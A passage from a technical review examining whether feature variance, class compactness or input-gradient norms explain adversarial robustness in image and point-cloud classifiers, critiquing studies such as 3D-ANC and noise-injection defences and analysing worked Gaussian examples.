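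Even the gains under weaker attacks may have little to do with geometry. Both networks were trained on data with 40% of the labels wrong, and the penalty makes wrong labels harder to memorise. At that noise level, a new linear layer trained on the features reached 80.5% clean accuracy for the compact network and 76.2% for the ordinary one. A network with higher clean accuracy will tend to have higher accuracy under a weak attack too. The paper reports no AutoAttack results and no check for gradient masking, but masking could only have made the compact network look more robust than it was, and that network showed no advantage under PGD.

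The paper also proves a robustness guarantee. If a picture's features lie entirely in its own block, and the weights of each class do too, no perturbation shorter than

logit of the true class ÷ ‖w_y − w_k‖

can change the prediction from class y to class k. But the perturbation in this theorem is a change to the features, not to the pixels. The guarantee would apply to real attacks only with a limit on how far a small change to the picture can move the features, and the penalty doesn't impose one.

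### A large gain on point clouds

*3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest improvement. It works with point clouds, which represent each object as a set of points in space, in this case 2,048. An attacker can move, add or delete points. On ModelNet40, a dataset of objects in 40 classes, the DGCNN network's average accuracy under five attacks rose from 27.2% to 80.9%, while the best competing defence reached 46.9%. Accuracy on unattacked inputs also rose, from 88.9% to 90.9%.

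The method builds the geometry of neural collapse into the network from the start. It replaces the weights of the last layer with evenly spaced vectors, one per class, and trains the features to line up with them. The vectors can rotate together during training, but the angles between them stay fixed. An extra loss pulls each object's features towards the direction of its class mean and away from the mean direction of the nearest other class.

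Huang and colleagues also measured how much each part contributed. The table shows the gain in average accuracy, in percentage points, under the same five attacks.

| Parts of the method | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced last layer | +38.1 | +47.5 | +28.3 |
| Last layer and rotation | +34.5 | +38.0 | +29.0 |
| Last layer and compacting loss | +31.7 | +48.6 | +29.2 |
| All three | +39.3 | +53.7 | +29.8 |

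Most of the gain comes from the new last layer. The loss that explicitly compacts the classes has mixed effects. Without rotation, it lowers accuracy by 6.4 points for PointNet and raises it by about one point for the other two networks. With rotation, it raises accuracy by 0.8 to 15.7 points. The new last layer may also compact the classes, but it is trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, which can change the scale of the logits and therefore how well an attack works.

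The finished method also removes outlying points from each object before classifying it. This step alone raised the ordinary DGCNN only from 27.2% to 31.4%, so it can't account for the whole gain. But choosing which points to delete isn't a smooth operation, so it could mask gradients. Huang and colleagues describe no attack adapted to their defence and no check for masking.

Results were less favourable under four further attacks designed to preserve the object's shape. DGCNN with the full method had an accuracy of 28.4% under one of them and 31.9% under another, while a rival defence that trains on mixtures of two objects scored 41.9% and 53.8% under the same two. The attacks have different budgets, so their results aren't directly comparable. But DGCNN's robust accuracy across the full set of attacks is at most 28.4%, so an average of 80.9% over five attacks clearly isn't robust accuracy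 in the usual sense.

The comparison with adversarial training is also hard to interpret. Adversarial training lowered PointNet's average accuracy from 39.5% to 25.3%, and accuracy was only 15.1% under the attack used in the training. Adversarial training is the most dependable defence on images, so this version was probably weak. The 3D-ANC results are promising enough to justify testing the method against adapted attacks, but they don't yet show that compact classes make a network robust.

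### Adding variance instead

Wang and colleagues take the opposite approach and add random noise to increase the spread of channel statistics, which attacks reduce. If m is a picture's average in one channel and s is the standard deviation of that average across the batch, the new value is

m + α × s × a random number drawn from a standard normal distribution.

They treat the standard deviation within each channel in the same way. With α = 1, the variance of the averages doubles.

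One paper offers a proof that attacks shrink the feature variance "with a high probability". The proof assumes that every attacked picture is a weighted average of clean pictures, which is unlikely for a photograph with a fine pattern of pixel changes on top. The paper's measurements are better evidence, since the variance fell steadily as PGD took more steps. But the added noise can't restore what the attack removed. The noise is independent of the picture's class, so all the extra variance is, on average, within classes. The reasoning behind 3D-ANC and CCAR implies that this should make the network less robust.

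The reported gains are very large. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18's accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 5.3% to 69.0%. One adversarially trained network's accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 0.5% to 83.7%, with a clean accuracy of 84.5%.

How the evaluation handles the noise probably explains most of this. Wang and colleagues leave the noise on during the attack, so each gradient comes from a single random draw. They don't mention averaging the gradient over repeated draws when they describe the attacks. When Popovic and colleagues did that averaging, the apparent gains from parametric noise injection disappeared. In an experiment on handwritten digits, using the noise only during training made little difference under a single-step attack. The benefit appeared when the noise was also on during attack and prediction.

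Noise disrupts the Carlini-Wagner attack particularly easily. The attack looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, so it tends to stop just past the decision boundary, and fresh noise at prediction time can then push the picture back. The attack reduced the accuracy of several adversarially trained networks without noise to below 1%, so it evidently had no tight limit on perturbation size. Such an attack should succeed on nearly every picture, and its failure against networks with noise is one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. On CIFAR-100, one network scored slightly higher under attack (59.0%) than on clean pictures (58.8%).

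AutoAttack gives a very different result. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially trained network, which had a robust accuracy of 46.82%, with 15 combinations of noise levels. The fine-tuned versions scored between 45.41% and 47.10%, and the two with the most noise in the channel averages scored lowest. The researchers attribute the small size of the gains to AutoAttack's targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen wrong class. A simpler explanation is that the earlier attacks were too weak to measure robustness in a noisy network.

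These results show that large reported gains in robustness can accompany either an increase or a decrease in feature variance. Gains under weak attacks are therefore poor evidence for any theory about variance, including the theory that more variance helps.

### Features that vary too little

Low variance can itself be a fault. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this using invertible networks, in which every pattern of activations corresponds to exactly one image. They combined the logits from one image with the remaining activations from a second, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first, so the network's decision had depended on almost nothing that a person would use to tell the two apart.

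These images show errors in which the picture's true class changes but the prediction doesn't. They aren't adversarial examples in the sense used for robust accuracy, because the attacker can change the picture by any amount. Penalising feature variance does nothing to prevent such errors and could encourage them. If a network maps every picture it calls a cat to the same point, its features can't be used to tell that one of those pictures actually shows a dog.

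Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the cross-entropy loss, which a network can minimize using only a few reliable cues that separate the classes. They add a loss term that discourages the network from leaving class information in activations the logits don't use, so that its decision depends on more of the image. It matters whether the features vary with the right things, and no single measure of spread can show this.

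### Batch normalization

Many networks already use batch normalization, which controls variance. During training, it subtracts each channel's average over the current batch and divides by the channel's standard deviation. This gives every channel a variance of 1, whatever the weights in the preceding layer, before it applies a learned scale and shift. Comparing networks with and without batch normalization is therefore a natural way to test whether controlling variance makes a network more robust.

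*Batch Normalization Is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) found that batch normalization reduced accuracy under small adversarial perturbations and under random noise by more than ten percentage points on five standard datasets. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) also found that it lowered robustness, while raising accuracy on clean data.

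The two groups explain this differently. Galloway and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, in networks with random weights, batch normalization makes gradients grow rapidly with depth. They also found that vulnerability no longer increased with input size when they replaced batch normalization with weight decay. Benz and colleagues argue that batch normalization makes a network rely more on patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by small perturbations. The accounts are compatible, since a network that relies on faint patterns needs large gradients to detect them.

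Controlling the variance of a channel can make a network more sensitive to attack. Suppose the channel's values have a standard deviation of 0.01 across a batch, and an attack can change them by 0.005. Batch normalization multiplies both numbers by 100, to 1 and 0.5. Their ratio stays the same, but the following layers now receive a change 100 times larger, which makes the network more sensitive unless their weights shrink to compensate.

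Batch normalization is an imperfect test of the variance explanation, however. It fixes a channel's total variance but not how that variance is divided between and within classes. A channel with a variance of 1 could separate cats from dogs perfectly or not at all. Batch normalization also speeds up training, allows higher learning rates and changes the effect of weight decay, any of which could affect robustness. The results count against the idea that controlling feature variance improves robustness by itself, but they provide little evidence about within-class variance.

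### The same features with a different classifier

In another experiment, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* keeps the features the same and compares the usual linear layer with a classifier that chooses the class whose mean is closest to the image's features. It argues that distances are less sensitive than linear scores. If an attack changes the features z by a vector e, the distance to a class mean w changes by a proportion of at most ‖e‖ ÷ ‖z − w‖. A linear score can change by a much larger proportion, especially if it starts close to zero.

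That argument relies on proportional changes in individual logits, but the predicted class depends on the differences between logits. Suppose the true class has a logit of 10 and a wrong class has a logit of 0.1. An attack that raises the wrong class's logit to 0.2 doubles it but reduces the margin only from 9.9 to 9.8. In the paper's ResNet-50, the features were almost perpendicular to the weights of the wrong classes, so logits near zero were common, and even small changes to them were proportionally large.

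A plain distance classifier is a linear classifier. The squared distance from a feature vector z to a class mean w is ‖z‖² − 2w·z + ‖w‖². The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest w·z − ½‖w‖². This is a linear layer whose weights are the class means. In a fully collapsed network, the distance classifier and the usual linear classifier would make the same predictions. Training a network with a distance classifier from the start can still produce different features, but the decision rule is not inherently more robust.

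The main experiments use a more complicated classifier that combines class means from the training data with class means from the current batch of test images. The original linear layer's predictions determine which class each test image is counted under. Adding this classifier to existing adversarially trained networks, with their features frozen, raised robust accuracy by 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 to 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 to 2.7 on ImageNet. Tests of simpler versions on one ImageNet network show where the gain comes from.

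| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear layer | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Plain distance classifier | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| Distance, without the training-data means | 78.4% | 58.4% |
| Distance, without the learned combination | 78.2% | 58.8% |
| Full method | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| Full method with linear scores instead of distances | 73.1% | 55.3% |

The plain distance classifier was less robust than the linear layer it replaced. The full method gained 2.3 points, and the last row suggests that distances contribute to this gain when the class means depend on the batch.

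Masking is a serious concern here because assigning pictures to classes is an abrupt, all-or-nothing step. The paper handles it more carefully than most. It creates adversarial examples by attacking the original linear network and a smoothed copy of the new classifier, tests them on the new classifier itself, and adds a gradient-free attack. Each score is the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks. However, the attacks on the original networks use those networks' own gradients, while the gradient-based attacks on the new classifier use gradients from similar models. This alone could account for a difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy.

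Because the features are frozen, their variance on clean images is the same before and after the change. Any real gain in robustness must therefore come from the position of the new classifier's decision boundaries, which no measure of feature variance captures.

### Correlations across networks

If variance doesn't cause vulnerability, it might still predict it. Huang and colleagues plotted accuracy under attack against the quality of the feature space for PointNet with various defences, and they describe the correlation as high. Their measure is the silhouette coefficient. For one object, let a be its average distance to the other members of its class and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other class. The coefficient is

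(b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b,

averaged over all objects. It ranges from −1 to 1, and high values mean compact, well-separated classes.

This evidence is weak because the comparison covers only a handful of defences on one architecture, and the accuracies come from the same five attacks, with no check for masking. The coefficient also counts differences that don't affect the classifier's output. For the eight cat and dog pictures with two features each, the coefficient is only 0.14, although the network classifies all of them correctly and most of the spread is in a feature that has no effect on the logits.

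The evidence from individual classes is no stronger, because Zhu and colleagues compared class spread only with clean accuracy. Neither study is a large test of whether within-class variance predicts robust accuracy. Such a test would need many networks that differ in architecture and training, like the collection of 1,344 that Kim and colleagues built. It would also need to measure the variance on test images and run a strong attack on every network.

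The relation is clearer when researchers measure the feature spread of attacked images. Su and colleagues adversarially trained networks with budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and attacked all of them at 8/255. Networks trained with larger budgets better preserved the collapsed arrangement of features for attacked images. But this nearly restates robustness, because an image whose features stay near its class mean during an attack will usually still be classified correctly.

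## How feature variance and the input gradient are related

Feature variance and the input gradient both depend on how strongly a network responds to changes in its input. Variance depends on the response to differences between real pictures, while the gradient depends on the response to any small change to the pixels, including changes that no camera would produce.

### The local link

Let J be the feature Jacobian at a picture, the matrix of slopes of every feature with respect to every pixel value. A small change u to the picture moves the features by about Ju. If natural pictures near this one vary with covariance S, the covariance of their features is approximately

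J S Jᵀ.

The same reasoning applies to the logit margin. Divide natural variation into perpendicular, uncorrelated directions, with variance s₁ along the first, s₂ along the second, and so on. If the slopes of the margin along those directions are g₁, g₂, …, then

variance of the logit margin ≈ s₁g₁² + s₂g₂² + …

To first order, an L2 attack with budget ε can lower the margin by

ε × √(g₁² + g₂² + …).

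Feature variance weights each slope by how much real pictures vary in that direction, but the attack doesn't. A steep slope in a direction where pictures hardly vary adds almost nothing to the variance, yet an attacker can exploit it fully. Feature variance and the input-gradient norm would carry the same information if pictures varied equally in every direction.

Real pictures are far from that case, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018) found that correlations between pixels fall off much faster with distance in adversarial perturbations than in the pictures. The perturbations therefore contain more fine patterns than natural variation does.

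The formula J S Jᵀ is accurate only if J stays roughly constant as the input varies naturally. That may be a reasonable assumption for slight changes in brightness, but not for all the pictures in a class. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients typically doubled within a fifth of a colour level, and two cat pictures usually differ by far more than that.

Over such distances, a feature's variance can be a poor guide to its slope. Suppose a feature equals 1 around every dark cat and −1 around every pale cat. Its variance is 1 if the two kinds are equally common, but its slope is zero at every picture. A feature equal to 0.01 × sin(1000x) has slopes of up to 10 but a variance of only about 0.00005. An attacker gains little from the second feature, since it can never change by more than 0.02.

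### A two-input example

The mismatch also appears when the formula is exact. Suppose two classes are equally common and each input consists of two numbers, both normally distributed within each class. The first, x₁, has class means of 20 and −20 and a within-class standard deviation of 10. The second, x₂, has class means of 0.3 and −0.3 and a within-class standard deviation of 0.1.

Model A has one feature, x₁, and model B has one feature, 10x₂. Each model uses its feature as the logit margin and predicts the class from the feature's sign. The last column of the table shows model A with its feature multiplied by 100.

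| Quantity | Model A | Model B | Model A, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class feature variance | 100 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Class mean to boundary, in standard deviations | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Norm of the margin gradient | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Average norm of the loss gradient | 0.02 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Class mean to boundary, in input space | 20 | 0.3 | 20 |
| Clean accuracy | 97.7% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Robust accuracy, L2 budget of 1 | 97.1% | 0% | 97.1% |

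Model B has a hundredth of model A's feature variance and better separated classes, but its decision boundary is about 67 times closer in input space. The relative variance of the logit margin (its variance divided by its squared mean) is also lower for B, at 0.11 compared with 0.25 for A, so a measure that corrects for scale would still wrongly rank B as more robust.

The gradient norm ranks A and B correctly, with norms of 1 for A and 10 for B. But rescaling A raises its norm to 100 without changing any predictions, and A then looks ten times as steep as B. The average loss gradient fails in the same way. Only the first-order input margin, the logit margin divided by the norm of its gradient, ranks them correctly in both comparisons.

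### Why small signals get large weights

Ordinary training tends to amplify small signals, as Model B does when it multiplies a tiny signal by 10. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*. They describe the data by its principal components, the perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. A component with variance s influences a linear classifier as much as the others only if its weight is proportional to 1/√s. A useful component with little variance therefore needs a large weight, which lets an attacker change the classifier's output substantially with a small change to the input.

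A linear classifier trained on handwritten digits mostly followed this pattern. Many components with very low variance had large weights, and weights tended to shrink as variance rose. The first component was an exception. It had the largest variance but also the largest weight, because it lies close to the line between the class means.

Bhagoji and colleagues trained classifiers on the high-variance components alone. Attackers needed perturbations up to five times as large to fool them, and clean accuracy usually fell by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. The attacks dated from 2017 and the datasets were simple, so the results are stronger evidence that low-variance components contribute to vulnerability than that removing them is an effective defence.

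Deep networks seem to fit a milder version of the pattern. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that adversarial perturbations generally avoid the input directions with the highest variance, but the largest individual contributions came from the middle components rather than the lowest. Perhaps the lowest components carry too little information about the class for a network to learn large weights on them.

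### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) turned this idea into a general account of adversarial examples. In the paper, a feature is any number computed from the input, not just an activation in the last hidden layer, and each feature is scaled to a mean of 0 and a total variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes y × f as small as possible on every input. A useful feature whose average becomes negative under this attack is a non-robust feature.

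In the two-input example, the usefulness of x₁ is 0.89 and that of x₂ is 0.95. An L2 attack of size 1 lowers these to 0.85 and −2.2, so x₂ is a non-robust feature. Ordinary training does not discourage the classifier from using x₂, because x₂ is the better predictor on clean data.

This definition also shows why compact classes don't imply robustness. If a feature has a total variance of 1 and the two classes are equally common, its average within-class variance is 1 minus its squared usefulness. Low within-class variance is then equivalent to high usefulness, and the definition of usefulness doesn't involve an attacker.

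The main evidence comes from two experiments on CIFAR-10. In one, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training set. For each training picture, they chose another picture at random and changed its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as to the original. They gave the changed picture the original's label, then trained a new network on the changed pictures in the ordinary way.

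| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, L2 budget 0.25 | PGD, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Ordinary, pictures built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures built from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data made the network somewhat robust, and the control in the third row rules out the construction as the cause. But at the larger budget, the network had less than a third of the robustness that adversarial training produced.

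The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough for classification. The researchers perturbed each training picture by at most 0.5 in L2 norm until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. A dog relabelled as a cat still looks like a dog to a person, so the whole dataset appears mislabelled.

A new network trained on these pictures still classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly when the wrong labels were random, and 43.7% when each class had a fixed wrong label. Guessing would give 10%. The fixed labels are the stronger test because a network that learned from visible traces of the original class would learn the wrong answer. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class in unaltered pictures.

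### Replications and objections

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the relabelling experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. It also built perturbations that fool one network but not others trained the same way from different starting weights. Training on those gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. Such perturbations appear to exploit quirks of a single network rather than predictive patterns in the data.

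These quirks are more common at small perturbation budgets. At 1/255, about 64% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network hardly changed the outputs of four sister networks. At 8/255, the usual budget, the share was 0.2%. Non-robust features therefore probably account for most successful attacks on ordinary networks at the usual budget, although this inference assumes that whatever transfers between sister networks comes from the data. Ilyas and colleagues themselves allow for other causes.

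The first experiment has held up less well. In the replication, the network trained on the "robust" pictures scored 42.2% at an L-infinity budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks on it at 8/255 also affected its sister networks, which suggests it had again learned non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also found little robustness in such networks under AutoAttack.

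Li and colleagues also object to the second experiment. They trained networks on either robust or non-robust features, using supervised learning and three methods that need no labels, such as reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. They then divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy reached when training on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

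That is a good reason to doubt that these patterns are very informative about what a picture shows, but a supervised classifier that relies on them is still vulnerable. Classifiers also rely on such patterns outside CIFAR-10. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Accuracy was well above chance on all five, including 59.2% on tissue images, where chance is 11%. Every network trained this way failed almost completely under AutoAttack.

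Non-robust features may also cause errors without any attack. In the main comparison in *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that for 4.3% to 5.0% of clean ImageNet pictures, an ordinary network was wrong and its adversarially trained counterpart was right. Removing fine detail let an ordinary ResNet-50 classify 31.8% of such pictures correctly. Some of this improvement is probably due to chance, because altering pictures selected for a network's errors will correct a few of them anyway.

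Synthetic data allow a cleaner test of what adversarial training does because the researcher knows which features are robust. In one such dataset, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that the network dropped exactly the non-robust features under adversarial training.

### The geometry of the data and of the attack

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a case that can be solved exactly, in which the two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The factor Σ⁻¹ divides by the variance, so the classifier gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little.

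The two-input example is a case of this model. The best weights are 20/100 = 0.2 for x₁ and 0.3/0.01 = 30 for x₂. The resulting classifier is 99.98% accurate, better than either A or B, but its boundary lies only 0.43 from the class means, so combining the robust feature with the fragile one gives a classifier nearly as fragile as B.

The distance that matters for accuracy measures each change relative to how much the data naturally vary in that direction, while the attacker's L2 norm weights all directions equally. The paper proves that, for a fixed total variance, the extra loss from an attack is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction, which is when the two distances agree. The theorem assumes that the attacker is penalized for the length of the perturbation and that the loss measures how well the normal distribution fits, so it doesn't directly give an error rate.

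Under robust training, the classifier behaves as if the data had a different covariance:

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the attack gets stronger. The added terms matter most in directions with little variance. Setting λ to 1 for illustration turns the example's variances of 100 and 0.01 into about 102 and 1.1. The weight on x₂ drops from 150 times the weight on x₁ to 1.4 times. The boundary moves out from 0.43 to 12, and clean accuracy falls to 97.9%.

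The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable in general. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one.

### Accuracy and vulnerability in the same directions

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for this overlap in trained convolutional networks. They collected DeepFool perturbations for many images and extracted the directions the perturbations had most in common. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) explained theoretically why the main shared directions of a network's gradients contain successful attacks.

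When Jetley and colleagues kept only the images' components along relatively few leading directions, the networks retained much of their accuracy. The same number of lowest-ranked directions gave far lower accuracy. They also confined DeepFool to different sets of directions, and it needed much larger perturbations in directions that the network used little for classification.

They infer that removing vulnerable directions must reduce accuracy and leave the network open to attack along the remaining directions. To test this, they shrank ImageNet pictures from 227 to 200 pixels per side and enlarged them again before classification. Accuracy fell by only 2 points, and existing DeepFool perturbations fooled the network on 33% of pictures instead of 100%. Doubling the size of the perturbations raised this to 77%. Making them ten times as large raised it to 98%, and their L2 norm was still only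 about 2% of the pictures' norm. Defences that discard low-variance components also need to be tested against larger perturbations.

These experiments show that ordinarily trained networks have this overlap, but not that every accurate classifier must. The Gaussian example suggests how robust training can reduce the overlap by moving weight onto directions in which an attack needs a larger perturbation.

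### Controlling the variance or the gradient

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, directly compared interventions on feature variance and on the input-gradient norm. They started from a finding that in the mouse visual cortex, the nth largest variance among the directions of neural activity is roughly proportional to 1/n. Stringer and colleagues had proved that, with infinitely many neurons, the response can be a smooth function of the image only if the variances fall slightly faster than 1/n.

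Nassar and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with a penalty that pushed the feature variances towards the 1/n pattern. The penalty made a network with one hidden layer more robust to PGD. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, it improved robustness when applied to all three layers but had no effect when applied only to the last. Forcing equal variance in every direction of the middle layer made the network less robust, and applying the penalty to the last layer did not restore the lost robustness.

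A penalty on the input gradient worked better than the variance penalty in both deeper designs, and the resulting networks didn't have the 1/n pattern. How variance is spread over directions can therefore affect robustness, but robustness doesn't require the 1/n pattern. The evidence is limited to handwritten digits and to attacks weaker than AutoAttack.

### The four combinations

For a linear classifier with normally distributed logit margins, a simple formula combines the two quantities. Let m be the average margin of a class, s its standard deviation and ‖g‖ the dual norm of the margin gradient. Then

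robust accuracy = Φ((m − ε‖g‖) ÷ s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Neither s nor ‖g‖ means much without m, so the table scales every classifier to an average margin of 1. Two of its rows are models A and B. The other two change the standard deviation of x₁ to 5 and that of x₂ to 0.2.

| Relative variance | Gradient norm | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.2 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
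|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.06) | Low (0.05) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| High (0.25), model A | Low (0.05) | 97.7% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Low (0.11), model B | High (3.3) | 99.9% | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| High (0.44) | High (3.3) | 93.3% | 69.1% | 15.9% |

- **Low variance, low gradient norm:** The classifier is accurate and robust. Adversarially trained networks come closest to this on their training pictures.
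- **High variance, low gradient norm:** Some inputs lie near the boundary or beyond it, which limits clean accuracy, but an attack adds few errors. TRADES networks, which were robust without collapsed features, may belong here.
- **Low variance, high gradient norm:** The classifier is accurate on clean inputs and fragile under attack, like an ordinary network with collapsed features.
- **High variance, high gradient norm:** Clean accuracy is lower, and an attack causes many further errors.

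Of the two steep classifiers, the one with higher feature variance has lower robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 but higher robust accuracy at 0.5. Both have an average input margin of 0.3. An attack smaller than that margin succeeds mainly on the inputs closest to the boundary, and higher variance puts more inputs there. An attack larger than the margin succeeds on the average input and fails only on inputs unusually far from the boundary, which are also more common when variance is higher. Lower feature variance can therefore raise or lower robust accuracy, depending on the budget, even when the gradient norm and average margin are fixed.

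In deep networks, high curvature can make the low-gradient rows too optimistic.
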